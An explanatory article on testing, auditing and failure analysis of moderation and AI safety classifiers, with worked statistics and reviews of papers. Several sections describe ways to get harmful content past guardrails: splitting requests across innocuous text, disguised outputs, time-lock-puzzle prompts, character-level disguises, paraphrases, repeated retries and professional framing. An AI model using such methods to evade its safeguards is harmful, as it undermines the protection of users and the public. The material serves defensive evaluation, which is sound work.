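# Security engineering for machine-learning moderation classifiers: testing, audits, vulnerability disclosure and failure analysis

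## Deployed classifiers and the four security practices

A moderation classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a score or a label, such as "hate speech", "spam" or "allowed", to a piece of content (a post, an image, an email, a request to a chatbot). Platforms and AI developers depend on these models because no human workforce could review everything. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) counts hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, of which Meta removed less than 1% for breaking its rules.

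The models fall into three families. Platform content classifiers screen what people publish. Spam and malware filters screen incoming email and files. Safety classifiers, also called guardrail models, screen requests to a generative AI model and its answers. Tolerance for error differs considerably between them. Email users expect a spam filter to miss something occasionally, and Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that a report of one missed message is of little use. A developer who fears that a chatbot could help someone build a biological weapon may block many harmless questions to prevent it.

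Security engineers use four practices to keep ordinary software reliable. They attack it themselves, let outsiders check their work, report and record the weaknesses anyone finds, and reconstruct what went wrong after a failure. All four also apply to classifiers, though less easily. They have to cover the whole moderation system, because the classifier only produces a score. The system also includes the input preprocessing, the threshold above which the system acts, the written policy, the human reviewers and the action itself.

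### The path of a post

Bluesky, a social network, publishes its moderation labels as an open log, which makes its moderation system unusually easy to study. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, collected the labels from 2025 and traced how Bluesky labels images. Bluesky sends images, and single frames from videos, to Hive, a company that sells vision classifiers. Hive returns scores between 0 and 1 for 128 visual classes, according to Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* Bluesky's own rule engine, Automod, then compares some of those scores with fixed thresholds. A score of 0.96 or more for self-harm produces the label "self-harm", and 0.90 or more for sexual activity produces "porn". The label determines whether the post is hidden, covered with a warning or shown by default.

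Errors can occur at the first step. Meta, which also looks for near-copies of content it has already judged, gives an example in its 2022 account of how its enforcement technology works. A screenshot of a false health headline makes the same false claim as the original, even with a menu bar across the top. A third image looks almost identical, but two changed words make the headline true. Matching software will remove the true version if it is too loose and miss the screenshot if it is too strict.

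The score can be wrong because the model lacks context. Singh and colleagues found a group of posts labelled "self-harm" that contained an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back, which users had posted to protest against the erasure of slavery's history. Text classifiers have a similar weakness. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that, averaged across languages, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% by hate score were profane or aggressive but did not target a protected group.

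A harmful image can go unlabelled even when a classifier gives it a fairly high score, because the score falls below the threshold or no rule uses it. To find out why Bluesky's automatic labels missed harmful images, Singh and colleagues took 336 labelled posts and searched a pool of 40 million for the most similar unlabelled post to each. They ran these matches through Hive and the published Automod rules, then judged by hand the 289 that still received no label. Thirty-six were harmful. In 22 of these, a score that Automod uses fell between 0.55 and the threshold. In the other 14, Hive had given high scores in classes for which Automod has no rule. The published rules date from 2024 and may not match the live ones exactly, though they reproduced 92.6% of the live labels. If the diagnosis holds, the 14 cases need new rules rather than a better model. Lower thresholds would catch the other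 22, but would also label any acceptable posts that score in the same range.

Many systems send doubtful cases to people. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) formalises one way to do this, using two thresholds. The system automatically accepts items that score below the lower threshold, automatically rejects those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a reviewer. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a production content-quality system with a single threshold, which operators set to keep the rate of missed items under a limit. People review the items that score above it, and auditors sample those below. At Meta, according to *How review teams work* (2024), each reviewer works through a queue, and posts that need context go to people with the right language and subject knowledge.

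Reviewers can only judge the posts that reach them. On Bluesky, people apply the labels "rude", "intolerant" and "threat", typically more than a week after the post appeared. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Singh and colleagues found 17 that deserved a label of the kind people apply, and Bluesky had labelled none of them. Reviewers also need to see the conversation around a post. The researchers judged replies without seeing the thread and agreed with only about half of Bluesky's "rude" labels. The missing context may explain more of that disagreement than errors by Bluesky's moderators do.

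The last stage is the appeal. Reversals on appeal set a minimum for a platform's error rate, but they are a poor estimate of it because most people never appeal. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by Meta staff, gives the example of a platform that makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 on appeal. Those reversals alone put the error rate at 4.7% or higher, so if the platform had promised at most 3%, it has broken that promise even if every other removal was correct. This reasoning holds only if the appeal reviewer saw the same evidence and applied the same standard as the first review. Appeals also can't detect a mistake that both reviews share. For example, if the policy manual defines a slang term incorrectly, the appeal reviewer will uphold the wrongful removal.

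### The path of a chatbot request

A request to a chatbot passes through similar stages within seconds. OpenAI uses three layers of defence. It trains the model to refuse, puts safety classifiers around it, and looks for abuse afterwards in offline analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, illustrates how the classifier layer affects users. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers check every request and everything else the model takes in, including files, stored memory and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The block may come before the answer starts or partway through it, and by default the system then passes the request to a less capable model.

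Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic's researchers built such a screen while keeping its compute use manageable. A classifier that needs little compute examines all traffic and sends whatever it flags to a more accurate classifier that needs more. Only the second can cause a refusal, so the first can be over-sensitive. In one version, the first sent about 10% of traffic onward. The first stage of the final version is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works on the chatbot's internal activations. The researchers ran this version silently alongside real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, against 0.38% for the previous generation. That flag rate is an upper limit on the share of traffic the system would wrongly refuse, but it does not measure how many harmful exchanges the system misses.

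A person has little time to step in between a question and its answer. People apply their judgement earlier, through the written rules that developers use to produce the training data, and later, through investigation and user feedback. Anthropic invites users to report mistaken blocks, which is the closest thing to an appeal in this process, but a report does not reopen the blocked request.

### Counting the errors

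A false positive is acceptable content that the system blocks or flags, and a false negative is violating content that it lets through. Recall is the share of violating items that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that violate. The false-positive rate is the share of *acceptable* items that the system flags.

Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 0.1% break the rules. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

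| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Acceptable | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 108,900 | 9,891,100 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 9,000 divided by 108,900, or about 8%. Eleven of every twelve flagged posts are innocent, although the classifier handles 99% of innocent posts correctly. The cause is the base rate: acceptable posts outnumber violating ones 999 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group swamps a high success rate on the small one. With base rate π, recall r and false-positive rate f,

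precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

The assumed base rate is realistic. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 was 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content was 0.20–0.21%. Meta also put the precision of its enforcement on Facebook at about 91%. To match that precision at the same recall, the imaginary platform could make only about 890 wrong flags a day, a false-positive rate of roughly 0.009%. Few systems achieve this with one classifier and one threshold, which is a major reason to use cascades and human review.

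The same performance can look very different depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter. A precision of 91% means that about one enforcement action in eleven was wrong. Both can be true because Meta acts on such a small share of what people post.

Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. According to its page *Precision* (2025), Meta estimates precision by having people re-label samples of the content it acted on, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. Measuring recall requires searching through everything the system let pass, where violations are rare. Singh and colleagues found only 27 harmful posts in their random sample of 1,000, and Bluesky had labelled 6 of those 27. Their recall figure of 22% is therefore rough, with a standard 95% confidence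 interval of about 11% to 41%.

### Failures with and without an attacker

These ratios describe how a classifier performs on the content it usually receives, but attackers send different content. If a filter misses one violating post in ten, an ordinary rule-breaker gets through occasionally, while someone who has worked out what the missed posts have in common can get through nearly every time. A bypass is an input altered or phrased so that a classifier wrongly passes it. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a generative model past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. Cunningham and colleagues tested an earlier Anthropic system and found that some attackers scattered a harmful request across innocuous text, while others had the model disguise its answer so that a classifier reading only the output would not recognise it. Anthropic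 responded with a classifier that reads question and answer together.

Many failures happen without an attacker. One cause is drift, in which slang, news events and the platform's own rules change while the model does not. A lower base rate alone reduces precision, which would drop from 8% to about 4% if violations on the imaginary platform halved and nothing else changed. Bad or inconsistent labels can corrupt measurements as well as the model. The prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributed to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected how reviewers labelled the samples. A faulty release can do damage faster than drift or bad labels. In the same quarter, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called a very brief period.

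### Flaw, vulnerability, incident

Security work needs separate words for a weakness and for the harm it leads to. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not involve an attacker or have hurt anyone yet. An incident is an event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation. A vulnerability, in the sense most useful for classifiers, is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to violate a security policy.

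By these definitions, Automod's missing rules are a flaw, and Meta's burst of wrongful enforcement was an incident. It is harder to say whether the missing rules are also a vulnerability. A user could exploit them on purpose, but a ban on pornography is a content rule, and the definition behind CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities, requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Cattell and colleagues proposed the broader term "flaw" for this reason. Their definition covers any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, which excludes the misses expected of a filter with 90% recall. It also depends on the developer having stated that intent and scope.

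### How the four practices connect

Adversarial testing is the search for inputs that make the system fail. It can find flaws but cannot show that none remain. An independent audit checks whether the testers tried the right things and whether the operator's claimed error rates hold up on data the operator did not choose. In vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it to the people who can fix it, and a public record lets others with similar systems look for the same flaw. After a failure, investigators use root-cause analysis to work out why it happened, why nobody caught it and what would prevent a repeat, and they turn their answers into new tests.

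The Bluesky study covers part of this cycle. Outsiders measured the misses and traced some of them to images that scored just under a threshold and images that scored high only in classes no rule covers. Bluesky could test both kinds of image before every change to its rules. The connection between organisations is weaker. Longpre and colleagues reviewed 12 reporting systems for AI flaws, consulted 49 experts, and found that organisations do not by default pass on the reports they receive, so a researcher who discovers a jailbreak that works on five companies' models has to file five reports.

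The four practices come from ordinary software, and classifiers differ from it in ways that affect all of them. One difference is that classifier errors are statistical. A program either has a particular coding error or does not, whereas a single misclassified post may be within the expected error rate. Cattell and colleagues argue that a report can therefore look damning without revealing any fault in the system, and that a vendor can dismiss a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot check.

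Repairs also have side effects, because retraining a classifier can change its decisions on any input, whereas a conventional patch usually closes one hole. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic warned of "more false positives as we refine these classifiers to respond to new threats" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The company chose to block almost all biology questions at first, then two months later rewrote the classifier's rules, produced new training data and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. It also says the company verified that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, but this does not show how many additional dangerous requests now get through, if any.

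The third difference is that most people use these models on the developer's servers and cannot see which version they are using. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Even announced changes can be hard to follow. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own platform on August 6, 2026, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow, so for a time the name "Fable 5" covered systems with different safeguards. A tester who reports a bypass in such a period has to record the date and the service as well as the model, and even then nobody may be able to reproduce it.

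## What testing can and cannot prove

A tester who sends 3,000 harmful requests to a safety classifier and sees it block every one can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 0.1% of such requests. This follows from the rule of three, under which the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n if n independent trials produce no failure. A classifier that misses a share p of requests has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of blocking all n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. A classifier that misses one request in a thousand would therefore still pass the 3,000-request test about one time in twenty.

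A tighter limit on the failure rate requires a proportionally larger test. A limit of one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. The trials must also be independent and come from the same population as the inputs the classifier will receive in use. If the tester wrote 30 requests and reworded each a hundred times, the result may be worth little more than 30 trials, for which the limit is about 10%.

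Small tests have a further weakness even when both conditions hold. Evaluation sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day, so failures too rare for the test will still occur in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to extract more information from a small test. For each query they estimated the probability that it draws out a harmful answer, even if it had not done so yet. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one succeeds is

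1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Much of this risk comes from the few queries most likely to cause a failure. Jones and colleagues found that the highest failure probability grows in a regular way as the number of queries rises, so they fitted a curve to the ten highest values in the test and extended it. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. They tested 2024 Claude models without a separate safety classifier, but the formula applies to any system with a small chance of failing on each input. Their forecasts assume that later queries resemble the test queries and that nobody adapts their queries to the system's responses.

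### Attackers choose their inputs and try again

An attacker breaks both assumptions. If a classifier always misses an unusual style of phrasing that appears in one violating post in a million, a random sample of 3,000 violating posts has a 0.3% chance of including an example. The tester will almost certainly correctly report a miss rate below 0.1%, but an attacker who has found the phrasing will get through every time.

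Attackers without such a phrasing can retry. If each try has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, after 100 tries and 95% after 300. This is the rule of three again, now applied to the attacker, who needs about 3/p tries for a 95% chance of success if each try succeeds with probability p. A test of 3,000 requests that finds no bypasses cannot rule out a bypass rate of just under 0.1%, and at that rate an attacker who also makes 3,000 tries will probably succeed. The test is therefore reassuring only about attackers who make far fewer tries than the tester did.

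The 63% figure also assumes that every harmful request has the same chance of success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead models how the chance varies between requests, using a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The table applies this model to three imaginary systems, each with an average bypass rate of 1%. In the middle column, most requests almost never succeed and a few succeed fairly often (a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9).

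| Tries per request | All requests at 1% | Chances vary widely | One request in 100 always succeeds, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |

A single-try score cannot distinguish these systems, and it does not reliably rank attacks. When Feng and colleagues ran two attack methods against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the method that did worse on a single try was ahead by the fifteenth. They used 100 tries per request to predict success rates at 1,000 tries, with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler baseline.

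The right-hand column looks safe only if the attacker needs one particular answer. An attacker who would accept any harmful answer can switch to a new request after each failure, which brings the chance back to 63% after 100 requests. Real tries are also rarely independent. Most classifiers give an identical input the same score every time, so a retry has to change something, and an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts. The success rate will fall if the operator suspends accounts after repeated blocks.

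### Finding the violations a classifier missed

Auditors of a live platform can sample posts at random, but few of those posts will break the rules. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 posts contains about 10 violations, and auditors must label all 10,000 posts to find them. If the classifier caught 9 of the 10, its estimated recall is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Estimating a recall of 90% to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 violations, and so about 140,000 labelled posts.

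Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure of how well a classifier catches toxic comments when most comments are harmless. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a crude keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million news-site comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter caught only 33% of the toxic comments, yet its accuracy was nearly 95%.

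Wei and colleagues also tested stratified sampling as a way to estimate recall. The auditor runs a second classifier over everything the system let through and sorts the posts into bins by score. People then label a random sample from each bin, with more samples from the bins whose violation rates are most uncertain. The auditor weights each bin's result by the number of posts in it. In the simulations, the best version needed about half as many labels as plain random sampling.

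Sampling by score band helps more when the classifier's scores separate the posts well. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier used at the Reserve Bank of Australia to find paragraphs about wages in notes of conversations with firms. Most wage paragraphs scored above 0.9, and very few scored below 0.6. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

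Harmful posts are rarer and harder to separate. The imaginary platform has 10 million posts a day, and its classifier catches 9,000 violations and misses 1,000. Suppose the auditor's scores put 800 of the misses in a top bin of 100,000 posts and leave 200 scattered among the other 9.8 million. With 5,000 labels in each bin, the auditor will find about 40 misses in the top bin, enough for a fair estimate of the 800, and usually none in the bottom bin. By the rule of three, finding none in 5,000 means that up to 0.06% of the bottom bin could still be misses. That is almost 5,900 posts, which would lower recall to 57%. Sampling this way still more than halves the variance of the estimate compared with labeling 10,000 posts chosen at random.

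Shortcuts can bias the audit's estimate. An auditor who labels only the top bin will report 92% recall whatever the bottom bin contains. If the bottom bin held 3,000 posts in a slang that neither classifier recognises, the true figure would be 70%. Leaving out the weights or replacing the human labellers with a model also biases the estimate. Wei and colleagues show that a poor scoring classifier makes the estimate less efficient but not biased, provided that people label a random sample from every bin. However, the estimate is correct only on average over many audits. In the example, about nine audits in ten would find no misses in the bottom bin and slightly overestimate recall, while the tenth would find one miss, count it as nearly 2,000, and greatly underestimate recall.

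### Formal limits on filters

Larger samples would narrow all these ranges. Some theorists have asked whether any filter could catch every harmful text. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that judge a text by its meaning rather than by fixed words or patterns, an approach it calls semantic censorship.

Glukhov and colleagues first consider a provider that wants to block programs according to what they do when run. Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs or none have that property. A perfect malware filter is therefore impossible. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not strictly apply to real computers.

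Glukhov and colleagues' argument about encoded text covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can re-encode its answer in any reversible way the user asks for, and that an encoded harmful text counts as harmful if the recipient can decode it. Any innocent text could then be an encoded harmful one. A filter that sees only the output cannot determine which code the user has in mind, so it has to forbid everything or allow everything. This result depends on how harm is defined. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines the forbidden outputs as a fixed set of texts, regardless of who reads them. Under that definition, an exact filter exists for any limit on length, although for some policies no general procedure can construct it. Glukhov and colleagues also accept that their strict result does not cover a filter that reads the user's request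 along with the answer.

Texts that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. A user can request them in separate conversations and combine them later, so a filter that judges one text at a time has no harmful text to detect. The user must already know how to divide the task and combine the results, which limits how much the model adds.

Amer and colleagues prove that if a model could produce any finite text, a filter can block exactly the forbidden texts only when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text violates it. For any other policy, a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate because it doesn't account for how often each text occurs. Infinitely many errors can together be so rare that no user ever encounters one.

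Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, address the more practical question of whether a filter with limited computing time can block harmful prompts. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for quickly sealing a message that nobody can open without a long computation. The attacker seals a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and uses the puzzle's random-looking digits to choose the words of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to recover and open the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell that the prompt contains one. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and that the filter cannot see the model's internal workings.

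In Ball and colleagues' analysis, output filters do no better, even with more computing time than the model. However, their theorem concerns harm that emerges only in the long run and that neither the filter nor the model can calculate. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if the harm is easy to recognise in the text.

The main objection is that the proof uses an artificial model, built to look for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions it finds in them. The theorem shows that some models defeat every fast outside filter, but it leaves open whether any deployed model does. Ball and colleagues answer in the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), that an outside body imposing a filter without access to the model needs one that works for every model. This argument is persuasive for a regulator, but a developer only needs a filter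 for its own model and can look inside that model. They also point out that guard models are usually far smaller than the models they protect, so the gap in computing power exists in practice.

These impossibility proofs do not cover classifiers that read the model's internal activations, such as the linear probe in Anthropic's newer screen. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) supports this approach by arguing that external guards miss the information inside the model. But the lack of an impossibility proof is not evidence that a probe works, and Glukhov and colleagues expect guarantees for such methods to be hard to establish.

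### The argument from attacker cost

Glukhov and colleagues want providers to treat harmful output as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring around the model. They do not recommend giving up on filters. Security engineers routinely protect systems they cannot make perfect by making attacks harder and limiting what an attacker gains from a successful one.

According to Amer and colleagues, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the least harm that such an output does. This minimum holds however low the filter's average error is on ordinary traffic. A better classifier lowers σ. Identity checks and account bans can lower α, and restrictions on what the model can reach or do can lower λ.

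An attacker with a 1% chance of success per try, at one cent per try, pays a dollar on average for a bypass. If the operator closes an account after ten blocked tries and a new account costs $5, each account gives the attacker just under a 10% chance. The average bypass then takes about ten accounts and costs over $50, with no change to the classifier. But the ban can also catch innocent users. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of acceptable posts, an innocent user will reach ten blocks after about 1,000 posts, so the operator would have to count blocks over a short period or have a person review each ban.

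This reply addresses the results about perfection, since an operator can tolerate infinitely many undetected texts if attackers rarely find them or gain little from them. It also partly addresses the problem of harmful results assembled from harmless parts, because monitoring can connect requests from one account, though not requests spread over several. For AI systems that take actions, Amer and colleagues show that exact control is sometimes possible. A monitor that observes every action and can stop it before it happens will perfectly enforce a ban on a specified list of actions, even though no filter can always predict from a program's text whether it will attempt one.

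The reply leaves the result of Ball and colleagues largely standing. In their construction, an attacker can produce a disguised prompt about as quickly as an ordinary user produces a normal one, so the attack takes little work from the start. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models resemble that construction closely enough for the work required to fall sharply. Attackers can also cut their costs by sharing what they find. A universal jailbreak that takes $50,000 of work costs $5 per person if 10,000 people use it before the developer responds. The reply's argument also fails for some large harms, because a cost that deters a spammer may not deter a state, and closing the account afterwards does not take back a dangerous answer.

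Nobody can certify such a filter as complete, either. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy defined by meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the kind of adversary, instead of promising that a system will never produce a certain output. Testers can measure a system against these targets. A tester who finds a bypass for $500 has shown that a bypass costs at most $500, but spending $500 without finding one doesn't show that it costs more, because someone else may know a cheaper method.

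## Fixed test suites for moderation classifiers

A fixed test suite is a stored set of inputs with known labels that a team runs against every version of a classifier. Random samples of live traffic contain few rare violations, so the suite's builders write or select difficult cases. A few hundred such cases can show whether a classifier handles misspelled slurs at all. However, the scores do not estimate the live error rate, because the suite has a different mix of cases from real traffic.

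### From a policy rule to paired cases

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) describe how they built a fixed test suite for hate speech classifiers. They listed 59 things a classifier should get right, drawing on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They kept 29 for which the correct answer was clear. They excluded humour because whether a joke is hateful depends too much on the values of the person judging it.

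Eighteen of the 29 tests contain hateful text. The other 11 contain harmless text, with each case differing as little as possible from a hateful one. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". A classifier that reacts only to the word "immigrants" will give both sentences the same label and get one wrong. Five trained annotators checked every case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and all others made from the same template, which left 3,728 of the original 3,901.

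They then tested four classifiers. Google's Perspective recognised 89.5% of the hateful cases but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It correctly passed 3.8% of sentences that negate a hateful statement (for example, that no member of some group deserves to die), and fewer than a fifth of those that quote or mention hate speech to condemn it. SiftNinja, another commercial product, recognised 9.0% of the hateful cases and 86.6% of the harmless ones. It would have ranked first on the harmless cases alone, so a suite has to report recall and false positives separately.

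The other two were research classifiers with the same architecture but different training data. On ordinary test data, their F1 scores (a single number that combines precision and recall) were almost equal, at 70.8 and 70.3. These scores did not show how differently the two classifiers performed on content about particular groups. On HateCheck, one correctly labelled only 35% of the cases about women but 71% of those about disabled people, while the other correctly labelled 52% and 37%.

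A suite for one language does not transfer directly to another. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but omits the tests for reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. Test suites can also use real posts. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) uses a Reddit dataset that pairs two comments from the same discussion, one that broke a named community rule and one treated as compliant. Real comments are closer to what a classifier will process in use, but treating a comment as compliant is a weaker guarantee of a correct label than agreement among four annotators.

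### Changes that should not alter the label

The next step is to change each case in a way that preserves its meaning and check whether the classifier's label stays the same. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Nobody has to label the new versions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied it to commercial moderation software in *MTTM*. They read 2,000 real messages, found 121 whose writers had apparently disguised toxic content on purpose, and derived eleven kinds of change to characters, words or surrounding text. They applied these changes only to toxic texts that the software under test had already flagged.

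The most effective change got 83.9% of abusive texts past Google's software and 82.5% of spam past Huawei's. At worst, about half of the spam got past Baidu's. Some changes had no effect on some products, which Wang and colleagues attribute to rules that clean up the text before it reaches the classifier.

These percentages cover only texts that the software caught in their original form. Recall after the change is the original recall multiplied by the share of those texts that the software still catches. Google's software flagged 1,306 of 1,633 abusive texts before any change, a recall of 80%. After the change, 83.9% of those 1,306 got through, so recall drops to about 13%, assuming the software doesn't start catching texts it originally missed.

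Wang and colleagues also trained an abuse classifier, added 300 of its failures to the training data and retrained it. The different kinds of change had fooled the classifier 12% to 81% of the time before retraining, but none did so more than 5.9% of the time afterwards. Accuracy on ordinary data fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%. This is a large gain from 300 examples, but the retest used the same kinds of change as the retraining, and all 300 added examples were toxic. The classifier may have learned partly that odd spelling means abuse. Testing it on harmless texts with the same alterations would have shown whether it had, so a suite should alter both members of each pair.

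Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested whether such a repair carries over to unfamiliar changes. They had a language model paraphrase chatbot answers and ran the results through six open guardrail models. At least one paraphrase reversed the label for 36% to 75% of the answers that a guardrail model had confidently rated unsafe, but for less than 1% of those it had confidently rated safe. The paraphrasing model was small and checked its own work, so some paraphrases may have changed an answer's meaning enough to make the reversed label correct.

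Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guardrails to give all paraphrases of an answer similar scores, which cut the average reversal rate by 45% to 81%. When they repeated the test with styles that the training had not included, such as legalese and pirate talk, the improvement carried over only in part. For Meta's larger Llama Guard 3 model, reversals of confident "unsafe" ratings fell from 58% to 37%. But false alarms increased, with reversals of confident "safe" ratings rising from 6% to 10% for that model and from 19% to 27% for IBM's larger Granite Guardian.

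### Using a suite as a release gate

A team can run the old and new versions of a classifier on the same suite and hold back the new one if it falls below set limits. Suppose that, out of 2,000 violating cases, the new version catches 60 that the old one missed and misses 40 that the old one caught. Recall rises by one percentage point. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the cases that changed and gives (60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The new version can still be much worse on one kind of content. If all 40 new misses and none of the new catches come from one test of 140 violent threats, recall on that test has dropped by about 29 points.

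A gate therefore needs limits for each test as well as for the total, with separate limits for false positives. With many tests, a few will fail by chance, so someone has to read the changed cases before deciding whether the classifier passes.

Averages have hidden this kind of regression in practice. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails, including four generations of Llama Guard, on a suite built from published policies. On Instagram's rules, Llama Guard's average F1 rose from 0.294 in the first generation to 0.605 in the fourth, but its F1 on hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third generation to 0.734 in the fourth.

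A single F1 score can also mislead. Kang and colleagues observe that the small version of Llama Guard 3 averaged 0.485 across their suite and the large one 0.423, and conclude that size alone does not guarantee better moderation. But half the cases in the suite are unsafe, so a coin toss would score 0.5, and neither result is evidence of a useful classifier.

The correct labels change whenever the policy does. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes 50,000 RedNote posts about hostility between men and women, which moderators labelled under the platform's policy. To simulate a policy revision, the researchers added exceptions to the rules, which changed 20% of the labels. A gate that still used the old labels would penalise a classifier for following the new policy.

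### Why scores fall on new prompts

A classifier that scores well on a public test suite may do worse on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on the 1,300 prompts from public datasets but 33.8% on the 145 written for the study.

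About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new prompts. Most models pass harmless prompts easily, so the last two columns of the table count only harmful prompts. These columns are calculated from Young's published totals, and the ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
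|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three strongest models still lose a great deal, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point fall in accuracy almost disappears because the model caught roughly a fifth of harmful prompts in both sets.

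Young suggests that the falls may be due to contamination, where developers trained their models on the public test prompts. The other main explanation is that the new prompts were harder. Many public prompts state a harmful aim outright, while most of the new ones place the request in a professional setting, such as a supplier asking how to get into a company's database. Across all ten models, the error rate was 96.8% on prompts with a corporate setting, compared with 9% to 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a public set of mostly direct requests. Some of the new labels are also debatable. One prompt labelled harmful asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question a staff trainer might well ask.

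The study's new prompts were both unpublished and written in a different style, so finding out whether memorisation or style caused Qwen3Guard's fall in performance would require new prompts in the old style. If Qwen3Guard caught 90% of these freshly written direct requests, memorisation could not be the main cause, but if it caught only 40%, memorisation would be the more likely one. Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove contamination. The difference in style is large enough to account for much of the fall on its own.

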